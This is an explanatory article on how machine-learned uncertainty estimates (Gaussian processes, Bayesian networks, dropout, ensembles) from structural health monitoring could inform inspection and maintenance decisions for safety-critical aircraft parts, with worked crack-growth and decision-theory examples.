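# Using machine-learned uncertainty in maintenance decisions for safety-critical aircraft parts

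## How are aircraft parts kept safe, and what would monitoring change?

Structural health monitoring uses data from sensors fixed to a structure to judge its condition. In many current designs, engineers train a machine-learning model on sensor signals from sound and damaged parts, and the model then estimates whether a new signal indicates damage. Some models give a probability with each estimate, which could help an airline decide whether to inspect a part, repair it, replace it or keep flying it. Airlines already manage cracks without such models, by inspecting parts on a schedule and replacing some at a fixed age. The probabilities have to fit into that system or replace some of it. The stakes are highest for safety-critical parts, whose failure could cause serious injury or the loss of the aircraft.

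### Fatigue and damage tolerance

Metal can break under a load that it has already carried thousands of times. On every flight the wings bend, the cabin inflates with pressurised air and the landing gear takes a jolt. These repeated stresses start minute cracks, mostly where stress concentrates, such as the edge of a fastener hole or the corner of a door frame. Engineers call the process fatigue, and they commonly describe the growth of a crack with the Paris law:

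da/dN = C (ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Y Δσ √(πa)

Here a is the crack's length, N the number of load cycles, Δσ the swing in stress during one cycle, and Y a correction for the shape of the part. C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each alloy. The length a appears on both sides, so a longer crack grows faster. The crack grows until it reaches the critical length, at which the part can no longer carry the load it must withstand.

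Most of this can be hidden from outside view. During maintenance on a Boeing 727 in 1998, mechanics noticed two cracks growing out from beneath a joint in the skin. When they took the joint apart, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, they found a hidden crack 51 cm long that had formed from many small cracks along one row of rivet holes.

Large transport aircraft fall under rule 25.571 in both the US and EU codes. The US version, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manufacturer to show that the aircraft will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout its operational life. Since 1978 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has required manufacturers to show this mainly through damage tolerance, the principle that a cracked structure must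 stay strong enough until someone finds the crack.

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) sets out how manufacturers should evaluate aircraft structure. The manufacturer identifies the elements whose cracking could contribute to a catastrophe, such as wing spars, pressure bulkheads, door frames and engine mounts. It then determines which loads the aircraft will meet and how much damage to assume. Tests and analyses must show that the damaged structure still holds. Where growing a real fatigue crack for a test is impractical, engineers may simulate one with a fine saw cut. The manufacturer uses the results to plan inspections that will find the damage in time, and lists them in the Airworthiness Limitations, a mandatory section of the maintenance instructions. Designing a structure with several load paths also helps, because neighbouring members can take up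 the load when one cracks.

Damage tolerance does not suit some parts, and the FAA gives landing gear as an example. The manufacturer may instead set a safe life for such a part. Mechanics then retire it after a fixed number of flights, landings or hours, whatever its condition, while the chance that fatigue has cut its strength below the design value is still low. A crack sensor is less useful here, because the part may lack the slow, detectable crack growth that damage tolerance relies on. A record of the actual loads on the part could still show how much of its safe life has been used.

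Another limit applies to the aircraft as a whole. Old airframes can develop widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks together weaken a structure that could have tolerated any one of them. The FAA does not accept inspections alone to manage this risk, so the manufacturer must also set a limit of validity, the number of flights or hours up to which full-scale tests show that widespread cracking will not occur.

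### Setting the inspection interval

Inspections have to fall between the time when inspectors can first find a crack and the time when it becomes critical. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects manufacturers to apply reduction factors to this period, so that inspectors typically find the crack well before the structure drops below its required strength. *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, an older revision of a U.S. Air Force standard, requires repeat inspections at or before half the time a flaw takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size.

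In an invented example, a crack grows at a fastener hole in a wing. Inspectors find it reliably once it is 1.5 mm long, and it becomes critical at 5 mm, 12,000 flights later. They inspect the hole every 6,000 flights, half that period, which gives them two chances to find the crack in time. In the worst case, the crack reaches 1.5 mm just after an inspection. The next inspection then comes almost 6,000 flights later, and the one after that comes just before the crack becomes critical.

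The crack grows faster as it lengthens over that time. With m = 2 in the Paris law, its length is multiplied by the same factor every thousand flights and reaches about 2.7 mm at the halfway point. With m = 3, which is closer to the behaviour of aluminium alloys, it reaches about 2.5 mm. In both cases the crack grows by roughly a millimetre in the first 6,000 flights and by more than two in the next 6,000.

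The benefit of having two chances to find a crack depends on the probability of detection, which is the chance that an inspection or sensor finds a flaw of a given size. If this probability is 90% at each visit and the two results are independent, inspectors miss the crack both times in one case out of a hundred. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because sealant that hid the crack at the first visit may well hide it at the second. Inspections can also produce false calls, which indicate damage where there is none and can take an aircraft out of service unnecessarily.

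All three numbers in the example can be wrong. If the aircraft flies rougher routes than the engineers assumed and the crack grows twice as fast, the window shrinks to 6,000 flights and the airline gets only one inspection. A second crack on the other side of the hole can have a similar effect, since neighbouring cracks may make each other grow faster. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2023), by a group of manufacturers, airlines and regulators that the FAA had asked about this, records a disagreement. The manufacturers had reviewed service experience and did not see crack interaction as a safety concern on its own. The airlines and regulators wanted a closer study of cracks found in the field before ruling it out. The EU version of 25.571 explicitly requires manufacturers to consider damage at multiple sites, while the US version mentions only widespread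 fatigue damage. British Airways and FedEx wanted the US text to cover multiple cracks more broadly, but the majority voted to leave it unchanged, and EASA considered the two texts to have the same intent.

The critical length can be wrong too. Cessna's twin-engined 400 series flew for years under damage-tolerance inspections. According to *Airframe and Powerplant*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the critical crack turned out to be much smaller than engineers had thought, and standard techniques could not find a crack before it reached that size, so no inspection interval would have worked. The problem would be milder in the wing example if the true critical length were 3 mm. The window would then be about 6,900 flights (with m = 2), and a 6,000-flight interval would no longer guarantee a second look.

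Someone also has to recognise that a part is critical. In November 2025 an engine tore away from a UPS MD-11 freighter as it took off from Louisville, and the crash killed 15 people. Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they had not realised the failure of a steel bearing in the engine mount could break the lugs that hold the engine to the wing, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). Boeing had earlier persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 take-off-and-landing cycles to 29,260, although it already had reports of seven such bearing flaws. In July 2026 the accident investigators' final report was still months away. Sensors on the bearing might have caught the problem, but someone would first have had to decide that the bearing needed monitoring.

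The FAA acknowledges in *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011) that directed inspections never find every crack, and that each new crack report makes undetected cracks in the rest of the fleet more likely. So once inspectors start finding cracks, the agency runs a risk analysis. It may then shorten the inspection interval, or order airlines to modify or replace the part across the fleet.

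The ordinary evaluation is deterministic and makes little use of explicit probabilities. Engineers calculate one crack growth curve and allow for uncertainty with a margin, such as the factor of two above. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, a chapter of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that the structure has to survive longer than the planned interval because analysis and laboratory tests may not capture everything about crack growth in service. The FAA does accept a probabilistic evaluation for some structure with several load paths, provided the manufacturer uses statistics from tests or operational experience to show that loss of the aircraft is extremely improbable. A model that assigns a probability to a particular hole in a particular wing is a less familiar kind of evidence.

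### What monitoring can tell

*Guidelines for Implementation of Structural Health Monitoring on Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines structural health monitoring to include sensors an aircraft already carries as well as new ones. Monitoring can check for damage directly, or it can record loads or environmental conditions that engineers can use to recalculate how fast a crack should be growing on that aircraft.

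Damage monitoring can answer up to five questions, which *A probabilistic risk-based decision framework for structural health monitoring* (Hughes, Barthorpe and colleagues, 2021) lists in a ranking that engineers know as Rytter's hierarchy. For the wing, the questions would be whether there is damage, which hole it is at, what type it is (a fatigue crack or corrosion, for example), how severe it is, and how much useful life remains, measured in flights before the crack reaches 5 mm. The review *Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* (2025) credits Rytter with only four levels and describes the question about the type of damage as a later addition.

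Errors at the lower levels of the ranking grow at the higher levels. Suppose the model in the example puts the crack at 3 mm. With m = 2, that leaves about 5,100 flights. If the estimate is off by up to half a millimetre, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,600 to 6,900 flights. With the next inspection 6,000 flights away, that error could determine whether inspectors have a chance to find the crack before it becomes critical. Hughes and colleagues also point out that most research in the field has gone into finding, locating and classifying damage, and much less into the decisions that follow.

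The sensors themselves work in quite different ways:

- Fibre-optic sensors, most often fibre Bragg gratings, reflect one wavelength of light, which shifts when the structure stretches.
- Piezoelectric sensors produce a charge under stress and change shape under a voltage, so they can both send ultrasonic waves through a panel and pick them up.
- Resistance strain gauges are thin conductors whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath them deforms.
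- Eddy-current sensors induce small currents in the metal, which a crack disturbs.
- Vacuum galleries are fine channels on the surface, and a crack that opens beneath one lets air leak in.

Engineers call a system passive if it only records what the structure does on its own, such as the faint sound of a growing crack, and active if it excites the structure and measures the response. Weather affects readings from both kinds. A fibre grating, for example, responds to temperature as well as strain, so engineers have to correct for temperature before they can rely on its strain readings. The 2025 review gives a temperature range of −55 °C to 40 °C for aircraft structures.

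### Adding to an inspection or replacing it

An airline can keep every required inspection and use the sensor readings as extra information. Inspectors still check the wing hole every 6,000 flights, but readings from a good sensor may lead them to check it sooner, for instance when the crack is at 2 mm. If the model misses the crack, the airline is no worse off than before, provided that nobody inspects less carefully because the model gave no warning. False calls cost money, and people lose patience if there are enough of them.

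The airline may instead want the authorities' permission to drop or postpone the inspection and rely on the model. Aviation engineers call this maintenance credit. Most of the savings would come from it, but it also makes a missed crack more dangerous, because the inspection that might have caught the crack has been dropped or postponed.

Suppose the airline and the regulator agree that mechanics will open up the wing only when the model gives more than a 5% chance of a crack longer than 1.5 mm. If the model gives 1% for a group of wings in which one in ten has such a crack, those wings stay closed and the cracks keep growing. Frequent readings may not help. A sensor could take one on each of the 12,000 flights, but if the glue under it has come loose, all 12,000 readings share the same fault and together provide about one chance of detection, perhaps less. Under the old arrangement, the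 factor of two allowed for a good deal of error. Much of that allowance now depends on the model's uncertainty estimate, so a wrong percentage is a safety problem.

Whether 5% is a tolerable threshold depends on the risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. If a galley bracket has a 5% chance of being cracked, the repair can be scheduled for a convenient time. The same chance of a crack in a wing spar is a much greater risk, because a spar failure could cause the loss of the aircraft.

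The percentage can combine two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and natural scatter, which more training data would not remove. For example, two holes drilled on the same day in the same panel will crack at different rates because the grains of the metal differ. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge or data, and more evidence could reduce it. It is a serious concern for aircraft parts because examples of real damage are scarce, and a model may have been trained mostly on laboratory plates. The distinction depends partly on what engineers measure. The effect of temperature on a fibre sensor looks like random noise unless engineers also record the temperature, in which case a model can learn the effect.

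Scatter and ignorance call for different responses. An airline can allow for scatter with a margin, as it always has, but ignorance is a reason to inspect the part, or to collect more data before relying on the model. A model that accounts only for scatter can give a confident prediction for a wing unlike any in its training data, and if the airline has dropped the inspection, no later check will correct an error.

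## How does a learned model put a number on its uncertainty?

Maintenance decisions can use several kinds of output from a monitoring model. A classifier gives a probability for each damage state. For the wing hole, it might give 90% for sound, 8% for a fatigue crack and 2% for corrosion. To train a classifier, engineers need signals from parts whose true state they know, including damaged ones. The network's last step turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, whatever the input, so the numbers look like probabilities even when they don't match observed frequencies.

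A regression model estimates a quantity, such as the length of a crack. If it gives a full predictive distribution, which spreads probability over all possible lengths, engineers can use that same output to work out the chance that the crack is longer than 1.5 mm or longer than 5 mm.

Other models give a distribution over remaining useful life. Engineers can calculate one from the crack length and a growth law, or train a model directly on records of parts that ran until they failed. In the wing example, a symmetrical bell curve over crack length becomes a lopsided curve over flights, because an extra half millimetre of crack takes away fewer flights than half a millimetre less would add.

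All of these models need examples of damage or failure, which are scarce. *Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* recommends unsupervised methods, which need no labelled examples, when damage is rare or of an unknown kind. One such method is the autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on healthy signals, so it rebuilds unfamiliar signals badly, and the rebuilding error serves as a novelty score.

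A novelty score is not a probability of damage, since a cold morning or a loose sensor can raise it as much as a crack can. To convert the score into a probability, engineers would need to know how often sound and cracked holes produce a given score, and how common cracks are. Suppose that 90% of cracked holes and 2% of sound ones score above some threshold. A hole above the threshold then has about a 4% chance of being cracked if one hole in a thousand has a crack, and about an 83% chance if one in ten does.

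### One network with two outputs

The simplest way to get a predictive distribution is to give a network two outputs, an estimate μ and a variance σ². The training examples come with the true value y, and training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is large when the network gives a small variance and its estimate is wrong. The first term grows with the variance, so giving a huge variance every time also scores badly. If the estimate is off by 1 mm, a standard deviation of 0.5 mm scores 1.31, one of 1 mm scores 0.50, and one of 2 mm scores 0.82. The score is lowest, and therefore best, when the standard deviation equals the actual error.

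This variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Two holes can produce the same signal with cracks of different lengths, and the network can learn how much those lengths usually differ. The variance does not show when a signal is unfamiliar. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the training rule gives less weight to examples with a large predicted variance, so regions that the network fits poorly can stay that way. Researchers have since proposed a reweighted version of the rule.

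The approach can work well on data similar to its training data. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network of this kind on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines that wear out. Its 95% intervals contained the true remaining life in 93.5% to 95.2% of cases across the dataset's four parts. However, the training and test engines came from the same simulator, which is about the easiest test such a model could face.

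### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts by similarity. Engineers first choose a kernel, a formula that turns the distance between two signals into a number for how closely the crack lengths behind them should agree. Before training, every signal has the same wide distribution of possible crack lengths. Each training example then narrows the distribution for signals similar to it. For a new signal x\*, the prediction is a bell curve with

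mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ Y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k\*

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training signals, and k\* contains the similarities between the new signal and each training signal. Y lists the known crack lengths with their average subtracted, σₙ² is the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. In the variance formula, the first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

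Suppose a Gaussian process starts with a variance of 1 mm², the noise variance is 0.1 mm², and there is one training example. For a new signal identical to that example, the standard deviation falls from 1 mm to 0.30 mm. The kernel's length scale sets how far similarity reaches. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the standard deviation is 0.82 mm at one length scale from the example and back to about 1 mm at three. The uncertainty therefore grows automatically as signals become less familiar, which is the main attraction of the method. *Robust impact localisation on composite aerostructures using kernel design and Bayesian fusion* (2025) uses it to locate impacts on composite aircraft structures.

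The standard deviation depends heavily on the kernel. If engineers double the length scale in the example, the standard deviation at the middle distance drops from 0.82 mm to 0.54 mm with no new evidence. The variance formula also doesn't include the measured crack lengths, Y, so badly scattered measurements widen the prediction only if engineers refit the noise or the kernel to them. The matrix K has a row and a column for every training example, and in the standard calculation, doubling the number of examples takes about eight times the work. Engineers with large data sets therefore need approximations.

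### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight, the adjustable numbers inside it. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. Engineers start with a broad distribution, the prior, and use Bayes' rule to update it with the training data D. To predict, they average over all possible weights w, each counted by its updated probability:

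p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If many settings of the weights fit the data but predict different crack lengths for a new signal, averaging their predictions gives a wide distribution. That width reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so it has to be approximated. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw many samples from the updated distribution. They are the most accurate option but take a great deal of computation. Variational inference is more common. It replaces the true distribution with a simpler one, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and fits it as closely as possible. This doubles the number of values to train. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) adds that Bayesian networks can be harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones.

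Gillis and Trappenberg explain why variational networks tend to be overconfident. A large network usually has many quite different weight settings that fit the training data about equally well. A variational network's simple bell curves gather around one of these settings and miss the rest, so its prediction leaves out how much the settings disagree.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. Engineers put the same signal through the network perhaps 100 times, with different units off each time, and get 100 slightly different predictions of crack length. The average is the estimate, and the spread represents epistemic uncertainty. If the network also outputs a variance, that variance represents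 the scatter in the data.

Monte Carlo dropout is popular because engineers who already use dropout can add it with little extra work. Training takes the same amount of computation, but each prediction takes 100 passes through the network, which could matter on a small computer inside an aircraft. The theory treats dropout as a crude form of variational inference, and it shares the weakness of staying near one solution. The size of the uncertainty also depends to some extent on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose for other reasons. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the approximation coarse and says that it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024) likewise warns that the method tends to underestimate uncertainty.

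### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks, commonly five. Engineers train each one separately on the same data, starting from different random weights, and average the results. The different starting weights tend to lead the networks to different solutions, a variety that a variational network misses. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method for deep networks in 2017 without any Bayesian justification, but researchers have since interpreted it as a rough way of averaging over several solutions.

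Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the computing resources of one. Versions that need fewer resources share most of the weights among the members, which can defeat the purpose of having several. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, behave almost identically. Near-identical members always agree, and an engineer could easily mistake their agreement for confidence.

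### Splitting the variance

For an ensemble whose members each give a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the total variance is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where M is the number of members and μ̄ the average of their means. To see where this comes from, imagine picking a member at random and drawing a crack length from its bell curve. The square of that length is, on average, the mean of σₘ² + μₘ² over the members. Subtracting μ̄² gives the variance, and the terms rearrange into the formula. The mean of the variances stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means for epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for dropout passes and for samples from a Bayesian network. *Constrained Recurrent Bayesian Forecasting for Crack Propagation* (2024) applies it to forecasts of crack length.

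In this invented example, five networks estimate the crack at the wing hole:

| Network | Estimate (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Variance (mm²) | Squared distance from 3.0 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 0.084 | 0.092 |

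The total variance is 0.084 + 0.092 = 0.176 mm², a standard deviation of 0.42 mm. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from differences between the networks. An engineer who looked only at the scatter would get a standard deviation of 0.29 mm and a 95% interval that has an upper end of about 3.6 mm, which leaves 3,400 flights. The full variance puts the upper end at about 3.8 mm, which leaves 2,700 flights.

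Reducing the ensemble to one mean and one variance also loses information. A single bell curve with a mean of 3.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.42 mm gives a 0.9% chance that the crack is longer than 4 mm. Averaging the five networks' bell curves gives 2.1%, nearly all of it from network 5. Both have the same variance, but the single curve more than halves the probability of long cracks, which are the dangerous ones.

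Five networks are also a small sample for estimating a spread. The usual small-sample correction, dividing by four instead of five, would raise the epistemic part from 0.092 to 0.115 mm². No correction helps if all five networks make the same mistake. If they were all trained on laboratory plates whose sensors had fresher glue than the ones in the wing, they might all predict 3.0 mm for a 4.5 mm crack, and the epistemic part would be close to zero.

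Researchers disagree about how far to trust the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori compared several methods in 2022, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites their finding that ensembles separated the two best. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that in the same experiment the aleatoric part was about the right size, while the epistemic part had a sensible shape but was far too small. Because the formula adds the two parts without rescaling them, such a small epistemic part almost disappears from the total. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since it depends on the type of model as well as on what engineers measure.

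Classifiers need a different formula because they give probabilities instead of lengths. Suppose all five networks give a 10% chance of a crack. In a second case, four give 0% and the fifth gives 50%. The average is 10% in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the second. Engineers usually measure this disagreement with entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. They take the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks. The result is 0 bits in the first case and 0.27 bits in the second. This measure can still miss real disagreement when every network spreads its probabilities thinly over many classes.

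### How the methods compare

Ensembles became the standard for judging other methods after comparisons from around 2019 and 2020 found them more accurate than variational networks and dropout, with confidence that better matched results, especially when the data changed. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate ensembles highest overall, with some reservations. The ensembles' lead shrinks once researchers correct each network's confidence, and an arrangement that takes less computation can recover much of the benefit. Some newer designs come close with a single network by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data, much as a Gaussian process does.

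Most of that evidence comes from image classification. For aircraft engines, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, compared six methods on a newer and more realistic NASA simulation than the one Sharma used. They trained and tuned the models on 33 simulated engines and tested them on 21 others. All six predicted remaining life about equally well, with typical errors of a little over eight flights, but their uncertainty differed:

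| Method | Hours per training run | Intervals on the test engines |
|---|---|---|
| One network with mean and variance | 1.4 | close to right |
| Bayesian network, radial version | 6.8 | close to right |
| Bayesian network, local reparametrisation | 8.7 | too narrow |
| Bayesian network, Flipout | 20.6 | too narrow |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.2 | too wide |
| Ensemble of five | about 7 (five runs of the first method) | too wide |

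The three Bayesian networks are all variational and differ in how they draw random weights during training. The simplest method, which also needs the least computation, performed surprisingly well even though it ignores epistemic uncertainty. One reason may be that scatter made up most of the total uncertainty on these engines, at least for the methods where Basora and colleagues could separate scatter from epistemic uncertainty. They did not try to split the ensemble's variance because they thought its five identically designed networks were too similar for the result to mean much. The same objection applies to the worked example above.

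In the benchmark, dropout gave intervals that were too wide, although the surveys warn that it gives too little uncertainty. Both can be true because the warnings are mainly about epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs, while the benchmark measured total uncertainty on mostly familiar engines. On three engines whose wear went beyond anything in the training data, every method gave slightly less uncertainty than on the others, and the predictions were poor.

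The averages also obscure a problem near the end of an engine's life, when the number of flights left matters most. Every method's errors became smaller, but the calibration of the Bayesian networks got sharply worse.

### Uncertainty as a sign of wear

In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator*, Thil, Read and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty as an indicator of engine health rather than attaching it to a prediction. They trained autoencoders on data from engines that had not yet worn, and used dropout to measure how much the rebuilding error varied from pass to pass. As an engine wears, its signals move away from the training data and this variation may grow. They fed the variation, along with several versions of the rebuilding error, to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict remaining life on the older C-MAPSS data.

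With all the indicators together, the typical error on the simplest part of the data was 11.23 flights, against 11.17 for the best published method. Thil and colleagues report beating earlier results on two harder parts of the data, in which engines can fail in two ways. The dropout variation alone was much less accurate, with an error of 19.74 flights on the simplest part and 31.21 on one of the harder parts. The other four indicators gave errors between 16.4 and 27.6 flights on that harder part.

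Thil and colleagues credit the improvement to separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but their results do not support this very well. A plain autoencoder, which cannot separate them, did better than a more elaborate variational autoencoder, which can. A safer interpretation is that the dropout variation adds some information to the rebuilding error. It belongs with the novelty scores, since nothing links a given value to a probability of failure.

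### Generated signals from a Hawk T1A

*Generative adversarial networks with Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty quantification* (Peiro and Impraimakis, 2026) uses vibration data from a full-size aircraft, a retired Hawk T1A jet trainer that the University of Sheffield shook in its laboratory. The paper's two experiments use a fibre-optic strain sensor and an accelerometer, both on the left wing. The "damage" was a mass added to the front edge of the right wing in one experiment and a panel removed from the left wing in the other. Neither is a crack, though both change how the aircraft vibrates.

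Because damage data are scarce, one study trained a network to generate artificial signals for the healthy and damaged states, while a second network learned to tell artificial signals from real ones. The study then kept dropout on, generated each signal 100 times, and divided the average spread by the average size of the signal. For the strain sensor, the result was 0.446 in both states of the added-mass experiment. With the panel removed, it was 0.521 for healthy signals and 0.524 for damaged ones. The accelerometer gave values between 0.327 and 0.464, again with little difference between the states.

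These numbers describe how much the artificial signals vary when different parts of the generator are switched off. A value of 0.52 does not mean a 52% chance of damage, and an engineer could not use it to tell a healthy wing from a damaged one. Peiro and Impraimakis propose the measure as a guide to whether the artificial signals are good enough to train with. They point out that signals with lower values generally kept more of the real signals' natural variety. The evidence comes from only four data sets and is mixed. The accelerometer in the panel experiment and the strain sensor in the added-mass experiment had nearly the same uncertainty, but the artificial signals varied 20% less than the real ones for the accelerometer and 65% less for the strain sensor.

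Adding artificial strain signals did little to improve damage detection. In the added-mass experiment, a separate classifier identified the state correctly 80.8% of the time when trained on real strain signals alone and 81.1% when artificial ones were added, a gain well within the variation between runs. For the missing panel, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.1%. Artificial accelerometer signals were unnecessary because the real ones alone gave more than 99.9% accuracy. An artificial data set with too little variety could also make a model overconfident, because the model would learn that signals vary less than they really do.

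### From single specimens to a larger part

Certification of a civil aircraft typically includes only one full-scale fatigue test, so engineers would like to train models on small specimens and use them on larger structures. Salinas-Camus, Carpentier and Eleftheroglou (2026), in *Probabilistic system-level prognostics in aerospace applications*, tried this at TU Delft with aluminium parts. The small specimens were strips with one notched hole, and the larger parts were three such strips joined side by side so that they shared the load. A machine pulled on each part repeatedly until it failed, while cameras measured how the surface stretched.

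The researchers trained two prediction models on four single strips. One, a hidden semi-Markov model, treats wear as a series of stages that last for varying times. The other, a particle filter, follows 5,000 possible strain curves and gives more weight to those that match the measurements. Each model gives a distribution of remaining life for each strip. To get the life of the whole part, the researchers repeatedly drew one remaining life for each strip and adjusted these values with a table of numbers describing how the strips affect one another. They took the longest life, assuming that the part survives until its last strip fails. They learned the starting values in the table from one three-strip part and tested the method on four others.

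On average, the adjustment cut the error from 7,580 to 6,820 load cycles with the semi-Markov model and from 7,900 to 7,320 with the particle filter. The uncertainty estimates were less reliable. The study's graphs show 95% intervals. With the semi-Markov model, the true life fell inside the interval 93% of the time on average, up from 92% without the adjustment. With the particle filter, it did so only 65% of the time, down from 70%. On one part, this coverage fell from 85% to 45%, while the intervals became about a tenth narrower and the error grew.

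Salinas-Camus and colleagues argue that coverage should not be the only measure, and that a score combining accuracy and width improved on every part. Their point is fair for prediction in general, but intervals that miss the true life more than half the time are a serious failing for a safety-critical part. The average score also does not show whether the part failed earlier or later than the interval allowed.

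Part of the problem may be that the method leaves out some uncertainty. It carries forward the uncertainty from the strip models, but Salinas-Camus and colleagues state that it does not represent uncertainty in the table itself or in the form of the model. The table started from the history of a single part, so its data were the thinnest and its epistemic uncertainty was probably large.

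## How does a damage probability become a maintenance decision?

To decide whether to ground an aircraft with an 8% chance of a fatigue crack, an airline also needs to know how likely the crack is to cause a failure before the next inspection, how bad that failure would be, and what the alternatives cost. Decision theory combines these into the expected utility of each action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In principle, the airline then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Hughes and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for monitored structures.

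### From damage to failure

The method combines several models. Hughes, Gardner and Worden (2023), in *Towards risk-informed PBSHM*, a later paper about monitoring whole populations of similar structures, list four:

- A classifier estimates from the sensor data how likely each state of damage is now.
- A transition model estimates how the damage will develop, with or without a repair.
- A failure model gives the combinations of damage that would make the structure fail.
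- A utility model puts a value on failure, on normal operation and on each action.

The failure model starts as a fault tree, which uses AND and OR gates to link the failures of single parts to the failure of the whole. Nuclear and space engineers have used fault trees for decades. Hughes and colleagues apply one to a truss, a lattice of metal bars, with four bays that each have two diagonal cross-members. A bay fails if both of its cross-members fail (an AND gate), and the truss fails if any bay does (an OR gate). If each cross-member has a 10% chance of having failed, independently of the others, then each bay has a 1% chance of having failed and the truss has about a 4% chance.

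The two cross-members in a bay probably don't fail independently, because when one breaks, the other takes up its load. If the other then breaks half the time, each bay has a 5% chance of failure and the truss has an 18.5% chance. Partly for this reason, Hughes and colleagues convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. It is unrelated to the Bayesian neural networks that estimate crack length. The network can represent dependence between parts, allow a part to have more states than "sound" and "failed", and use a classifier's probabilities directly. Engineers can read off the probability that a particular member has failed, so inspectors know where to look first.

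The last step is to add the possible actions and the utilities to the network. Software then calculates the expected utility of each sequence of actions and picks the sequence with the highest.

### A truss in the laboratory

Hughes and colleagues tested the method on a one-metre aluminium truss. They removed one of the eight cross-members at a time, loaded the truss with 10, 20 or 30 kg at each of eight points, and measured the strain in the 12 horizontal and vertical members. This gave 192 sets of readings from the damaged truss. They had no measurements from the undamaged truss, so they simulated another 192 sets for the test. All the training data were also simulated.

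The classifier used a detector, which flagged 175 of the 192 damaged readings as abnormal, and then a neural network, which identified the missing member correctly 59.9% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Much of the difficulty arose because the load did not pass through the missing member in 72 of the 192 cases, so removing it barely changed the strains. Hughes and colleagues deliberately kept the weak classifier to see how uncertainty would affect the decisions.

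The program chose between doing nothing and performing maintenance at two successive times, and maintenance always returned the truss to perfect condition. Hughes and colleagues compared its choices with those it would have made given the true state of the truss. The two agreed in 716 of 768 decisions (93.2%). The program chose unnecessary maintenance in 40 cases and failed to choose maintenance that was worth doing in 12.

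The second moment inflates the 93.2%, because the best choice then was always to do nothing and the program got all 384 of those decisions right. At the first moment it chose correctly in 332 of 384 cases, or 86.5%. The comparison also uses the same utilities and the same model of future damage on both sides, so it can't show whether either was realistic. Hughes and colleagues say they set the utilities "somewhat arbitrarily", and they chose the maximum load, about 6,900 kg, so that an undamaged truss would have a 0.5% chance of damage in each time step.

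### When repair pays

The utilities were 15 for a truss that is operating, −285 for one that has failed, −100 for maintenance and 0 for doing nothing. Let p be the chance that the truss fails in the next time step if nobody repairs it. Looking one step ahead, and assuming that a repair removes the risk entirely, the expected utilities are

do nothing: 15(1 − p) − 285p = 15 − 300p

repair: 15 − 100 = −85

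Repair is better when 15 − 300p is less than −85, or when p is above 100/300, one in three. In general, the threshold is the cost of the repair divided by the loss from a failure. If the repair leaves some risk, the reduction in p has to exceed the threshold. A repair that also protects the truss in later steps is worthwhile at a lower p per step, and the experiment used a three-step planning horizon.

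If failure costs three times as much as maintenance, the threshold for doing maintenance is a one-in-three chance of structural failure, which is unacceptable in an aircraft. If failure costs 10,000 times as much, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000.

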